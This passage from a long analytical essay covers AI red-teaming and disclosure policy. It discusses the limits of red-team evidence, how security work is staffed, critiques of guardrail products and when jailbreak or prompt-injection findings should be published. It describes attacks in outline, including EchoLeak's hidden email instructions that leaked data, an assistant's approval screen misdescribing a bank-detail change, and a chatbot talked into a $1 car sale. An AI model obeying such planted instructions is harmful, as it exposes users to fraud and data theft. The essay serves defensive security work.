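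Even in a sincere exercise, the findings depend on what the testers are told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then used a language model to attack itself and four others under 45 sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. No human testers took part, and the instructions came from only five original templates, so something else about those templates could explain the difference. The paper also argues, independently of this result, that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", so companies should publish the instructions, or at least describe them, along with the results.

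Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test result can reveal. A simple version of the idea compares a product that never fails with one that fails at rate h per attempt. If n independent attempts all fail to cause harm, the odds that the product is the safe one rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − h)ⁿ

With 300 attempts and a failure rate of 1 percent, the factor is about 20, so a clean result is strong evidence. If the failure rate is one in 100,000, the factor is only 1.003, and a clean result is almost no evidence. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with limits of this kind and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

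Stronger attackers can improve these odds by making an unsafe product fail more often. But Kaur's analysis also covers adaptive and automated attacks, and a test's value depends on how well it distinguishes a safe product from an unsafe one, not on how many attacks succeed. If 300 attempts to make the email assistant divert a payment all failed, that would be good evidence against a common way to do it but very little evidence against a rare one, so the company still needs to limit how much money a single mistake can move.

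## Who should do the security work in a product team

Limiting how much money a single mistake can move is a simple fix, but someone has to insist on it, even if it delays a release that colleagues have worked on for months. Companies give security work to the people who build the product, security engineers who work alongside them, a central red team that serves many products, or outside auditors, and many companies use more than one.

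| Who tests | What they know best | What they are likely to miss | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | The code, recent changes and what users need | Attacks that exploit their own mistaken assumptions | The product manager |
| Security engineers in the team | The design and the reasons for it | New techniques seen in other products, and flaws they have got used to | The product manager, the head of security or both |
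| Central red team | Attacks that worked on other products | Details of the business, and changes made after the test | The head of security |
| Outside auditors | Common failures at other companies | Whatever the contract leaves out or the company doesn't show them | The company that pays them, and sometimes a regulator |

### Builders and embedded engineers

Microsoft's *Think Like an Ethical Design Hacker* shows designers and other builders how to find ways to abuse their own features before anyone else does. In one example, an assistant rightly refuses to show a secret access key, but then explains which roles can see it and who owns the project. An attacker could use those details to decide whom to deceive. A designer can fix this by shortening the refusal, which takes no skill at attacking models. The designer is also likely to realise that an honest employee now needs another way to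 find out whom to ask.

The guide's main case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers revealed in June 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant leak private data when the user asked for a summary, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft says the flaw harmed no customers. It treats the flaw as a design problem as well as an engineering one, because the app loaded outside content automatically and gave the user no sign of it. Microsoft's builders knew about the automatic loading, but outsiders at Aim Labs found the attack.

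Builders' tests usually miss the attacks that the builders didn't expect. An engineer who assumes that nobody will paste an email into the chat will leave out both the protection and the test for it. Secure-design advice can reach many engineers. Microsoft gave an earlier version of its secure-design toolkit to more than 22,000 employees, but that figure doesn't measure how many flaws the toolkit prevented.

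A security engineer inside the team can question these assumptions early. Microsoft (2026) extended its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices required of its developers since 2004, to cover AI. Its security staff are supposed to write requirements and threat models with engineers and test fixes under real conditions. Microsoft wants this to feel like a partnership rather than policing. It also says AI risks often begin in business processes and screen design, which the older lifecycle left to other specialists.

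But a security engineer who spends a year with a team also comes to share its deadlines. If the product manager decides their pay, they have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw that would delay the release. A company can reduce this pressure by letting the head of security decide their pay and promotion. Embedded engineers can also become isolated from one another. Microsoft's design guide warns that separate teams building their own agents may end up with inconsistent checks on data and permissions.

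### Central red teams and outside auditors

*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande) describes how Google tests whether the protections its builders have made work. One team studies real attackers and passes their methods to a central red team, which tries them on Google's own systems. Another team turns the findings into automatic checks, so the red team can move on to new attacks. Few product teams could do all this themselves.

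A central team can't test everything either. Microsoft's AI red team averaged a little over 20 operations a year up to October 2024, while a product that changes every two weeks has 26 releases a year. Microsoft advises companies to automate most checks and save human reviews for their most critical systems. OWASP (2025), in its guide to red teaming generative AI, prioritizes products that face customers, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions. The email assistant would be a priority, but the central team might still test it only once a year.

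The team might also test the wrong part of the product. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on flaws in models, and that AI and cybersecurity specialists need to work together more. A red team with this narrow focus could spend two weeks testing the assistant's model and never look at its approval screen.

Outside auditors can check a company's claims about its own product. The US government agency NTIA advises in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) that such evaluations may be necessary for the riskiest systems. But Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts the price of outside red teaming at from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a full assessment. At the higher price, a small company would have to choose which releases to test.

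Outsiders' findings also depend on what they can see. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that testers' time, computing power and access varied with who was on the team. An auditor without the source code could spend days looking for a flaw that an engineer on the team could point to in minutes. An auditor who only reads records can confirm that the company ran all its tests but may not notice that the tests were weak.

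### Closeness and distance

The people who know a product best are often the least free to criticise it. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) notes that a company's own assessment benefits from access to relevant material. But an insider who reports a serious flaw may embarrass a friend or a manager. This may have happened to a Chinese red teamer whose boss hinted that the defenders should win.

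A weakness does the company no good until someone with the power to act hears about it. If f is the chance that a tester finds a weakness and r the chance that they report it plainly, then

chance that the decision-maker hears of it = f × r

With invented numbers, an insider might find 80 percent of serious weaknesses but report only 60 percent of those plainly, so the decision-maker hears of 48 percent. An outsider might find 50 percent and report 95 percent of those plainly, which comes to about the same. If both test the product independently, the decision-maker hears of about 73 percent (1 − 0.52 × 0.525). The company can improve these results by protecting the insider from the product manager and giving the outsider the source code.

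Outside auditors can also be biased, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. The company can reduce this pressure by setting the fee in advance and having the auditor report to the board as well as the product manager.

A small company can get a review with some independence without paying an outsider. The US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework, as reproduced on myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-1.3*, calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. An engineer from another product team would count. They wouldn't be judging their own design decisions, though they might still hesitate to embarrass a colleague.

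### Purple teaming

In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together and learn from each other. Google does something like this. Its red team attacks, the staff who detect intrusions see whether they notice, and the two groups look for gaps together. The defenders learn about attacks that nearly worked, which might never appear in a written report, and the attackers learn which repairs would make the product useless.

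Engineers who work closely with a red team may learn to block only the attacks that team knows. Suppose there are 50 ways to attack the email assistant, and 20 of them work. The red team knows 25 of the 50, including 10 that work. After several months together, the engineers have blocked those 10, and the red team's success rate has fallen from 40 percent to zero. An outside attacker who knows all 50 still has 10 that work. The product is safer than before, but much less safe than the red team's results suggest.

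The red team can check for this by holding some attacks back until a final test. These attacks must use techniques the engineers haven't seen, not just new wordings. If the repairs dealt with underlying causes, many of these attacks should fail. Before the release, the red team must reveal any that work, or it would knowingly leave customers exposed.

Familiarity also makes progress harder to measure. OWASP suggests tracking how quickly a red team discovers weaknesses, but that rate can fall either because the product has improved or because the testers have run out of ideas. Occasionally bringing in a new tester helps the team tell which.

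### A small team, stage by stage

Suppose six people build the email assistant: a product manager, a designer, three engineers and a security engineer who spends half her week on another product. They report to the company's managing director and buy their model from a large AI company.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a meeting about its draft guidance, separates AI developers, who build and train models, from deployers, who decide how to use a model and put it into service. It also lists governance staff, who have legal and management authority, and end users. This team is mostly a deployer. It can't retrain the model, so its security work mainly involves permissions, ordinary code, screens and the choice of supplier.

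| Stage | Who owns each task | What stops the team from going on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Product manager lists the possible harms; security engineer leads the threat model | A tool that can send mail or move money with no limit or approval |
| Prototype | Engineers build permissions and automatic tests; designer tries the approval screen on real clerks | Any action that can bypass the permission check |
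| Pre-release | Security engineer organises the attacks; product manager measures usefulness | A missed release limit, an open critical finding or an off switch that fails |
| Operation | Engineer on call watches for trouble; security engineer turns incidents into tests; product manager informs customers | A new model or tool that hasn't passed the tests |

At the design stage, the team asks whether the assistant needs to change suppliers' bank details. The security engineer knows how a fraudster would use this feature, and the product manager knows how many customers have asked for it. If few have, the team can leave the feature out and avoid a lot of testing.

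During the prototype stage, the builders should do most of the testing themselves, because the product changes daily and a formal red-team exercise would soon be out of date. Grzelak and colleagues recommend putting predictable code around the model where possible, because engineers can test that code with ordinary software tests. They can test the permission check this way, but they need to run the model repeatedly to test it.

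The security engineer helped design the protections, so she may share the builders' blind spots. Before release, she asks an engineer from the company's other product to attack the assistant, and pays for a few days of outside testing if the budget allows. The testers attack the whole assistant, not only its model.

Once the assistant is in use, the engineer on call must be able to turn off its sending and payment tools at any hour without asking anyone. Shutdown mechanisms are one of six areas in Microsoft's new AI guidance, and OWASP recommends rehearsing for incidents. The team should also rerun its tests whenever the supplier updates the model, even if the team's own code hasn't changed.

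### Who may accept a remaining risk

No team will fix every weakness before a release, so somebody has to decide which ones are tolerable. That person shouldn't be the engineer who built the feature or anyone whose bonus depends on the release date. OWASP suggests four levels of severity and leaves each business to define them. The email team might let the product manager accept low and medium risks, but only the managing director accept high ones. Nobody could accept a critical risk, such as a reliable way to divert payments, so the release would have to wait or go ahead without the affected feature.

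Whoever accepts a risk should write down what could happen, who would be harmed, what limits the damage and when the decision expires. For example, the product manager might accept for three months that hidden instructions distort 3 percent of summaries in tests, provided that every payment still needs approval. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can easily become permanent. If customers would bear the loss, the company should also tell them about the risk.

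It is less clear whether the security engineer should have a veto. A veto would let her stop a dangerous release, but colleagues would blame her for every delay and might press her to approve releases. Without it, they might ignore her. A reasonable compromise is to let her block a release until the managing director has read her objection and signed a decision. OWASP likewise wants critical findings to reach senior management quickly, and suggests this may be the most important test of a mature red team.

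### Comparing the published guidance

Microsoft, Google, NIST and OWASP all want security work to start early and continue after release, but each concentrates on a different part. Microsoft focuses mostly on helping engineers build secure products. Its six areas are threat modelling, monitoring, protecting an AI system's memory, controlling agents' identities and permissions, publishing models, and shutdown.

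Google pays more attention to checking the result. Its Secure AI Framework groups protections into data, infrastructure, model, application, assurance and governance (Curry and Chuvakin, 2025, *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*). Google recommends that governance staff complete a risk self-assessment, discuss the results with technical teams and audit the protections regularly. Grzelak and colleagues explicitly leave risk management out of their paper, so a team can't use it to decide who may accept a remaining risk.

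NIST comes closest to settling who should do the security work. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that NIST's draft profile for AI, published in December 2025, lists security outcomes and ranks each at one of three priority levels. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, some of which asked for clearer responsibilities. In May 2026 it said it preferred to assign a role to every outcome, so that a company could show auditors that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity". It also acknowledged that this could be complicated and too rigid because job titles vary so much. NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, shows that the agency is still reviewing comments.

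OWASP gives the most detailed advice on red teams in its guide, but following it all would overwhelm a team of six. OWASP recommends that a red team have regular contact with specialists in risk, information security, incident response, law and ethics, among others. But it also warns that AI red teaming has limited value in a company that hasn't established secure software development. This warning is probably the most useful advice in the guide for a small team, because it suggests getting permissions and code review right before paying for sophisticated attacks.

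Nearly all of this organisational advice is based on experience rather than on comparisons between different arrangements. Microsoft and Google describe their own practices, while NIST and OWASP draw on the views of many practitioners. That experience is useful, especially when it concerns mistakes, but companies have little reason to publicise arrangements that failed. Nobody appears to have assigned different arrangements to similar AI products and counted the weaknesses that remained.

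A large company could fairly easily compare embedded security engineers with a central red team. It could take 20 similar products and randomly assign ten to get an embedded engineer and ten to get the same number of hours from the red team. After six months, the same outside testers would attack all 20, and the company would compare the serious weaknesses they found and how useful each product still was.

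### Schulhoff's case against guardrail products

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff argues that much of the protection a team without enough security staff might buy is worthless. Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a series of public contests in attacking AI, and helped write the study in which Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences.

Schulhoff describes a sale in which a vendor attacks a company's chatbot with automated software, shows the alarming results to the head of security and then sells a guardrail, a detector that screens the model's inputs and outputs. He says the demonstration proves little, because such software can break every current model. The guardrail would fail too if the vendor attacked it with the same software. He adds that vendors usually rely on static tests, which make guardrails look much better than they are.

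He also argues that there are so many possible prompts that a guardrail which stops 99 percent of attacks still lets an enormous number through. When his contests included guardrails, people kept trying until they got past them.

Schulhoff thinks companies should use ordinary security measures, such as restricting an agent's access to data and isolating any code it runs. He thinks testers outside the leading AI companies should concentrate on the connections between the model and other software. Companies should also have someone who understands how AI differs from ordinary software. For example, an engineer who patches a bug can be almost certain that it is fixed, but one who retrains a model can't. Schulhoff thinks this person will probably be an AI researcher, though he also suggests retraining security staff. A summary of his Lenny's Newsletter interview, *The coming AI security crisis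 (and what to do about it)*, describes the solution as combining AI and security expertise.

His argument about the number of prompts is weak because that number is a poor guide to how long an attacker will take to find one that works. One reader commented that there are just as many ways to deceive a person, but that a person will usually become suspicious after a few attempts. Seeing earlier attempts can help models too. Jain and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often when the defending model could see previous ones.

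Nasr and colleagues, including Schulhoff, also concluded that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Contestants had prizes to win and no fear of arrest, so guardrails that didn't deter them might still deter some criminals.

Schulhoff is also too quick to dismiss the risks of simple chatbots. He says a company needn't worry about attacks on a chatbot that has no tools, or on one that only looks things up in documents with proper permissions. But according to Microsoft's design guide, a user manipulated a car dealer's chatbot in 2023 into "agreeing" to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1. Instructions planted in a document can also make a chatbot give a customer false information. A guardrail might not prevent either problem, but the company still has to deal with them.

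Schulhoff recommended CaMeL, the design that separates planning from untrusted data, but said it fails when an agent has to both read and send email. In February 2026 he added a note saying that he had misdescribed CaMeL and that the attack he had in mind doesn't work against it. He also sells courses and red-teaming services, so he gains if companies spend money on training and testing instead of guardrails.

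He argues convincingly against relying on a guardrail, but less convincingly against having one at all. The email team should first restrict payments and outgoing mail. It could then test a detector on its own product with adaptive attacks and ordinary mail, and keep the detector only if it stops enough attacks to justify the false alarms.

### Finding people with both skills

OWASP's list of essential skills for a red team includes AI systems, attacks on machine learning, prompt writing, penetration testing, social science, threat modelling and clear writing. Hardly anyone has all of these skills, which is one reason to build a team of people with different backgrounds.

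*AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA* (Villamil, 2026) reports the views of two industry analysts at a security conference in August. One, Jon Oltsik, said that organisations will need penetration testers for AI agents and specialists in AI regulation. These views are informed opinion, not a survey of unfilled jobs. Microsoft's design guide cites a Gartner poll in which 85 percent of organisations worried about people manipulating AI, but the poll measured concern, not a lack of staff. Hiring may not be enough. *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) says that defenders will also need new policies, budgets and ways of thinking.

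NIST has asked whether AI security needs new jobs or just extra training for people in existing jobs. For the email team, extra training seems much more realistic. Most of its security work involves permissions, code and approval screens, which good software engineers already understand. Adaptive testing needs rarer skills, but the team can hire a supplier for a few days at a time, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project offers criteria for choosing one.

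### Pressure from governments

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

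A board committee lets auditors report to someone other than the managers whose work they are judging. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with auditors.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further and requires large developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The six-person team building the email assistant is far too small to be covered, but it could ask its model's supplier what the auditors found. The team would still have to check for itself that the approval screen shows the right account number.

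## When knowledge of an attack should be published

In the exercise on the email assistant, a stranger's attachment made the approval screen describe a change of bank details as routine record-keeping. The engineers needed the exact email and the steps to repeat the attack to fix the screen. A fraudster could use the same information against any other assistant whose model writes its own approval text, so the team can't fully warn every other builder without also teaching some attackers how to carry out the attack. If it warns nobody, other companies' customers remain exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

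### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products argued for years over when to publish those flaws before settling on coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately, the developer confirms the flaw and prepares a repair, and the finder publishes once the repair is out or an agreed period has passed, usually 90 days (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). The delay gives users time to get the repair before attackers read about the flaw. Developers also have a reason to hurry because of the deadline, whereas a company that could keep a flaw secret forever might never pay to fix it.

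When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can handle the negotiations. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. The center receives reports, arranges repairs with all the affected companies and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders has improved security in various industries and made companies release patches much sooner.

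This works best when one identifiable company is responsible for the flaw and can remove it completely, the fix reaches users quickly, and everyone can tell that it worked. AI products often don't meet these conditions.

### Incomplete repairs and unclear owners

Retraining may make an attack succeed less often without stopping it, so it's unclear when the model counts as fixed and the finder may publish. It can even be unclear whether there is a flaw to report. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of prompt injection against its agents only if the attack works at least half the time. The false payment attack worked in 3 of 20 attempts, so it wouldn't qualify, but a fraudster who sent it to 1,000 users could expect about 150 of them to see a misleading approval screen.

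Some companies turn reports away on the grounds that the problems are hard to fix. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) analysed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. In their policies, Google says that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI says that some problems can't be fixed directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

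Developers can use a detector to block a known attack fairly quickly, but Nasr and colleagues showed that determined attackers get past detectors. An embargo can still be useful if it ends once the developer has had time to block the reported attack and limit the harm from similar ones. An embargo that lasted until nobody could jailbreak the model might never end.

One weakness can also affect many companies' models. In the public contest on indirect prompt injection, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others. Someone who reported such an attack only to that model's developer would leave the other models exposed, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

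But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If a finder tells 12 companies, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of leaking the report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 31 percent (1 − 0.97¹²).

It may also be unclear who has to act. The email team's supplier could train its model to resist the malicious attachment, but only the email team can change the approval screen. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it, because the same model may run on a website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. A hosted product can also change without notice, so if the attack stops working, the finder may not know whether the company repaired the flaw, whether it switched to another model, or whether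 the attack failed by chance.

### The argument for openness

Nasr and colleagues published the methods they used to break 12 defences, although they recognised that attackers could misuse the methods. In their ethics statement, they write that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous", because people would keep building and using defences that only appear robust.

The argument for publishing strong attacks depends on four claims: people rely on defences that are weaker than they look, publication lets them discover this, real attackers would find many of the weaknesses anyway, and defenders who learn that a defence is weak can do something about it.

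Their results are good evidence for the first claim. The third claim is also plausible for these defences, since existing attack methods were enough to break them.

The second claim is a clearer reason to publish the results and methods than to publish working attacks. The results alone would have warned readers not to trust static tests, but readers needed the methods to check the results or run the same tests on their own defences. The paper also prints several successful attacks, some cut short. These show that a successful injection needn't look malicious, which is useful to anyone designing a detector, but a description could have made much the same point.

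The fourth claim depends on the defender. A team that learns its detector is weak may not be able to buy a better one, but it can restrict its agent's permissions.

Openness also puts pressure on companies, because a report with a publication date is harder to ignore. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a legal incentive to ignore reports, because a record of a known risk could later help someone sue the company for negligence. They also argue that secrecy prevents governments and the public from learning how common jailbreaks are and how quickly companies respond.

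### The argument for restriction

OpenAI, by contrast, will not release GPT-Red, the model it trained to attack other models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't get GPT-Red's malicious abilities.

Withholding the tool makes sense if attackers couldn't easily build something similar, if it would greatly help them, and if defenders can benefit without having it. Few criminals could afford the computing power used to train it. The tool would especially help unskilled attackers, because it writes, tests and revises attacks by itself.

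Defenders benefit from GPT-Red without having access to it, but mainly if they use OpenAI's models. A company whose assistant runs on another developer's model gets little benefit and can't use GPT-Red to test its own product. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's claims about how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's attacks by running it themselves. But releasing GPT-Red would be most dangerous for companies whose models had never been trained against it.

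OpenAI could share more of the benefit by testing other companies' products itself. It has done this at least once, when GPT-Red attacked the vending machine agent built by Andon Labs. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards were being tested. It therefore told the public what GPT-Red had made the agent do, such as cutting prices, before the repair was finished.

### When publication helps defenders more

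Nasr et al. and OpenAI can both be right, because publishing an attack has different effects in different cases. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out conditions for judging whether attackers or defenders gain more. They wrote during a debate over text generators such as OpenAI's GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed arguments from software security, and they doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

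Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain most if they didn't already know about the problem, publication gets more people working on it, and an effective solution exists that can spread easily.

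Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A developer can often write a complete patch within weeks, automatic updates deliver it, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Locks can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys.

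A rough calculation shows how strongly exposure to an attack depends on whether a repair exists. Suppose 100 companies sell assistants with the same flaw in the approval screen. Each month that one company's product still has the flaw while attackers know about it counts as one product-month of exposure.

- If the team stays silent, attackers find the flaw after ten months, and each company then takes three months to notice and repair it. That makes 300 product-months.
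- If the team publishes everything immediately, each company takes one month to repair its product. That makes 100.
- If the team first warns the companies privately, 80 of them repair their products before publication and the other 20 take one month afterwards. That makes 20.

If no repair exists, silence leads to 1,400 product-months of exposure over two years (100 × 14), and immediate publication leads to 2,400 (100 × 24). The numbers are invented, but they show why a policy that is sensible for one flaw can be reckless for another. In practice, companies could switch off the affected feature, so publication might do some good even without a repair.

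Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research often resembles the locks more than the software. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice. The fraud exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny.

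Prompt injection is somewhere in between. Attackers can discover simple injections themselves, as the thousands of successful attempts in public contests show, but an attack that took a system like GPT-Red to find would probably stay secret for longer. Once someone publishes a working injection, copying it takes almost no skill, so publication can help even beginners. However, Jain and colleagues found that attacks that work on one model often fail on another, so a copied injection may not work.

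Repairs to the model are incomplete, but repairs to the product, such as having ordinary code write the approval text, can be very effective. Some repairs are also easy to distribute. The developer of a hosted model can change it for all users at once, but can't change copies people have already downloaded. A flawed approval screen is even harder to fix everywhere, because every company that made the same mistake has to correct its own product.

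Publishing a general description of a design flaw like that one, along with the repair, seems clearly right once the team has protected its own customers. Nobody has a list of the companies that let a model write its own approval text, so the team can't warn them privately. Builders can act on the description immediately, and it doesn't include a working attack email. The exact wording that fools a particular model is a better candidate for secrecy, at least until the model's developer has had time to respond.

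Someone else may soon publish that wording, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for the finder to publish it, because everyone in the field could use the same excuse. They say researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

### Releasing some parts and not others

The choice isn't just between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A team can release some parts of its knowledge and withhold others.

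| What the team releases | How it helps defenders | How it helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | Customers can avoid the affected feature | They know where to look |
| Its class | Builders can check their own designs | Skilled attackers can work out their own version |
| Success rates | Buyers can compare products | They can choose the weakest target |
| Working examples | Engineers can repeat the attack and test a repair | Unskilled attackers can copy them |
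| Automated tools | Teams can test their own products repeatedly | They can produce new attacks on new targets |

The risk to others generally increases down the table, but the benefit depends on who receives the information. The approval-screen engineers needed a working example, while most other builders only need to know the class of attack and how to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that withholding the code may not protect people for long, because a paper often prompts others to make the attack easier to use.

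When OpenAI released information about GPT-Red, it described the class of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning and gave success rates for an older model and a newly trained one, but it did not release the tool. Naming the class probably did little harm, since Ye and colleagues found it independently.

In 2024 Microsoft open-sourced PyRIT, its toolkit for testing generative AI, so that researchers could look for weaknesses in their own systems. The licence doesn't stop anyone from using it on other people's systems. But Microsoft says red teaming still relies heavily on human expertise, and that tools such as PyRIT help with creating prompts, running attacks and scoring the answers. An attacker who downloads PyRIT therefore saves time but still has to know what to try. GPT-Red gained much of that knowledge in training, so the two companies' choices are more consistent than they first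 appear.

Microsoft also argues that defenders can deter attackers by making an attack cost more than it is worth. A free testing tool makes it easier for both sides to find weaknesses, so the argument supports releasing PyRIT only if enough defenders use it and fix the weaknesses they find. That seems likely, because defenders have to test many things repeatedly while an attacker needs only one success, but none of the evidence here measures how many defenders do so.

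Google gets much of the benefit of outsiders' attack knowledge without publishing the attacks. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that the company collects attacks from researchers in its reward programme and uses them to build detectors. The paper describes Google's defences by type, such as detectors, confirmation requests and the removal of suspicious links. When Gemini blocks a malicious instruction in a document, it also shows the user a notice with a link to more information. The notice warns the user without teaching them the attack, although an attacker practising on their own account could use it to learn which attempts get caught.

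Secrecy can also lose its value once others can easily find the same attack. In 2026, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), the scale is based on how much ability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. The last two closely match conditions in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper. SecurityBrief UK reports one of Anthropic's examples, the software flaw Log4Shell. A model that found the flaw before it became public would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it today gives them none because ordinary scanners can find it too.

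The same reasoning suggests that someone who finds an attack should set a date to reconsider what to withhold. A dangerous prompt injection may become almost harmless within six months if the developer has blocked it and few people still use the old model.

### Finding the right person to tell

Private disclosure requires someone to receive the report. Of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. The data ends in August 2025, and companies were revising their policies quickly, so the situation may have improved.

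The reporting channels that exist differ greatly. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Three of the researchers, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

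In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by 34 researchers, proposed a more orderly system. The Knight Institute summarises its three parts as protection for researchers, better reporting, and infrastructure to coordinate the response. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre, who led the proposal, calls the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West".

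Majumdar and colleagues suggest coordinating through a central organisation, which would tag each report with the models and harms involved. Companies and governments would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, might subscribe to reports about a particular version of its Llama model.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, is an attempt to build part of this system. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material may be illegal, so FLARE-AI directs those cases to the proper authorities. For other reports, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, security organisations and databases should receive it.

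A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, and reporters choose who receives them. At its release it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had tested the form with security researchers but had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Even a perfect system for delivering reports would work better for flaws in models than for flaws in product designs. It could send a report about a Llama model to Meta, but it couldn't identify every small company with a flawed approval screen. Those companies will probably hear about the flaw only if someone publishes it.

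### What bounty programmes cover

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 40 percent of the companies they studied had one. But a company with a bounty may not accept reports about its model's behaviour. Ten of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks did. The companies most consistently accepted reports of familiar security failures, such as one customer gaining access to another's data.

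This pattern makes some sense. An injection can harm an identifiable victim, and a company can often trace the harm to a missing permission check. A jailbreak may only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, and OpenAI gives both as examples of what it won't pay for. But the same exclusion can leave out jailbreaks that help someone build a weapon.

OpenAI's public safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covers injections that make a user's agent leak private information or take a harmful action. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says Google's programme excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, while Longpre and colleagues say it covers three of Google's four categories of prompt attack. These accounts probably differ because Google counts injections that harm another user's account or data as security flaws, but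 not those that only change what the model writes.

For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the following options in August 2026.

| Company | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private programmes for particular harms | Accepted applicants only, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, for weapons | Private programme | Accepted applicants only, with no publication without consent |
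| Anthropic, for cyberattacks | Public but unpaid programme for Claude Fable 5 | No confidentiality agreement; publication after coordinating the timing |
| Google | Feedback and legal forms inside its products | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No stated commitment to reply |
| Meta | Outside the scope of its programme | None |

The email address may not be much use. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful requests, including one about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

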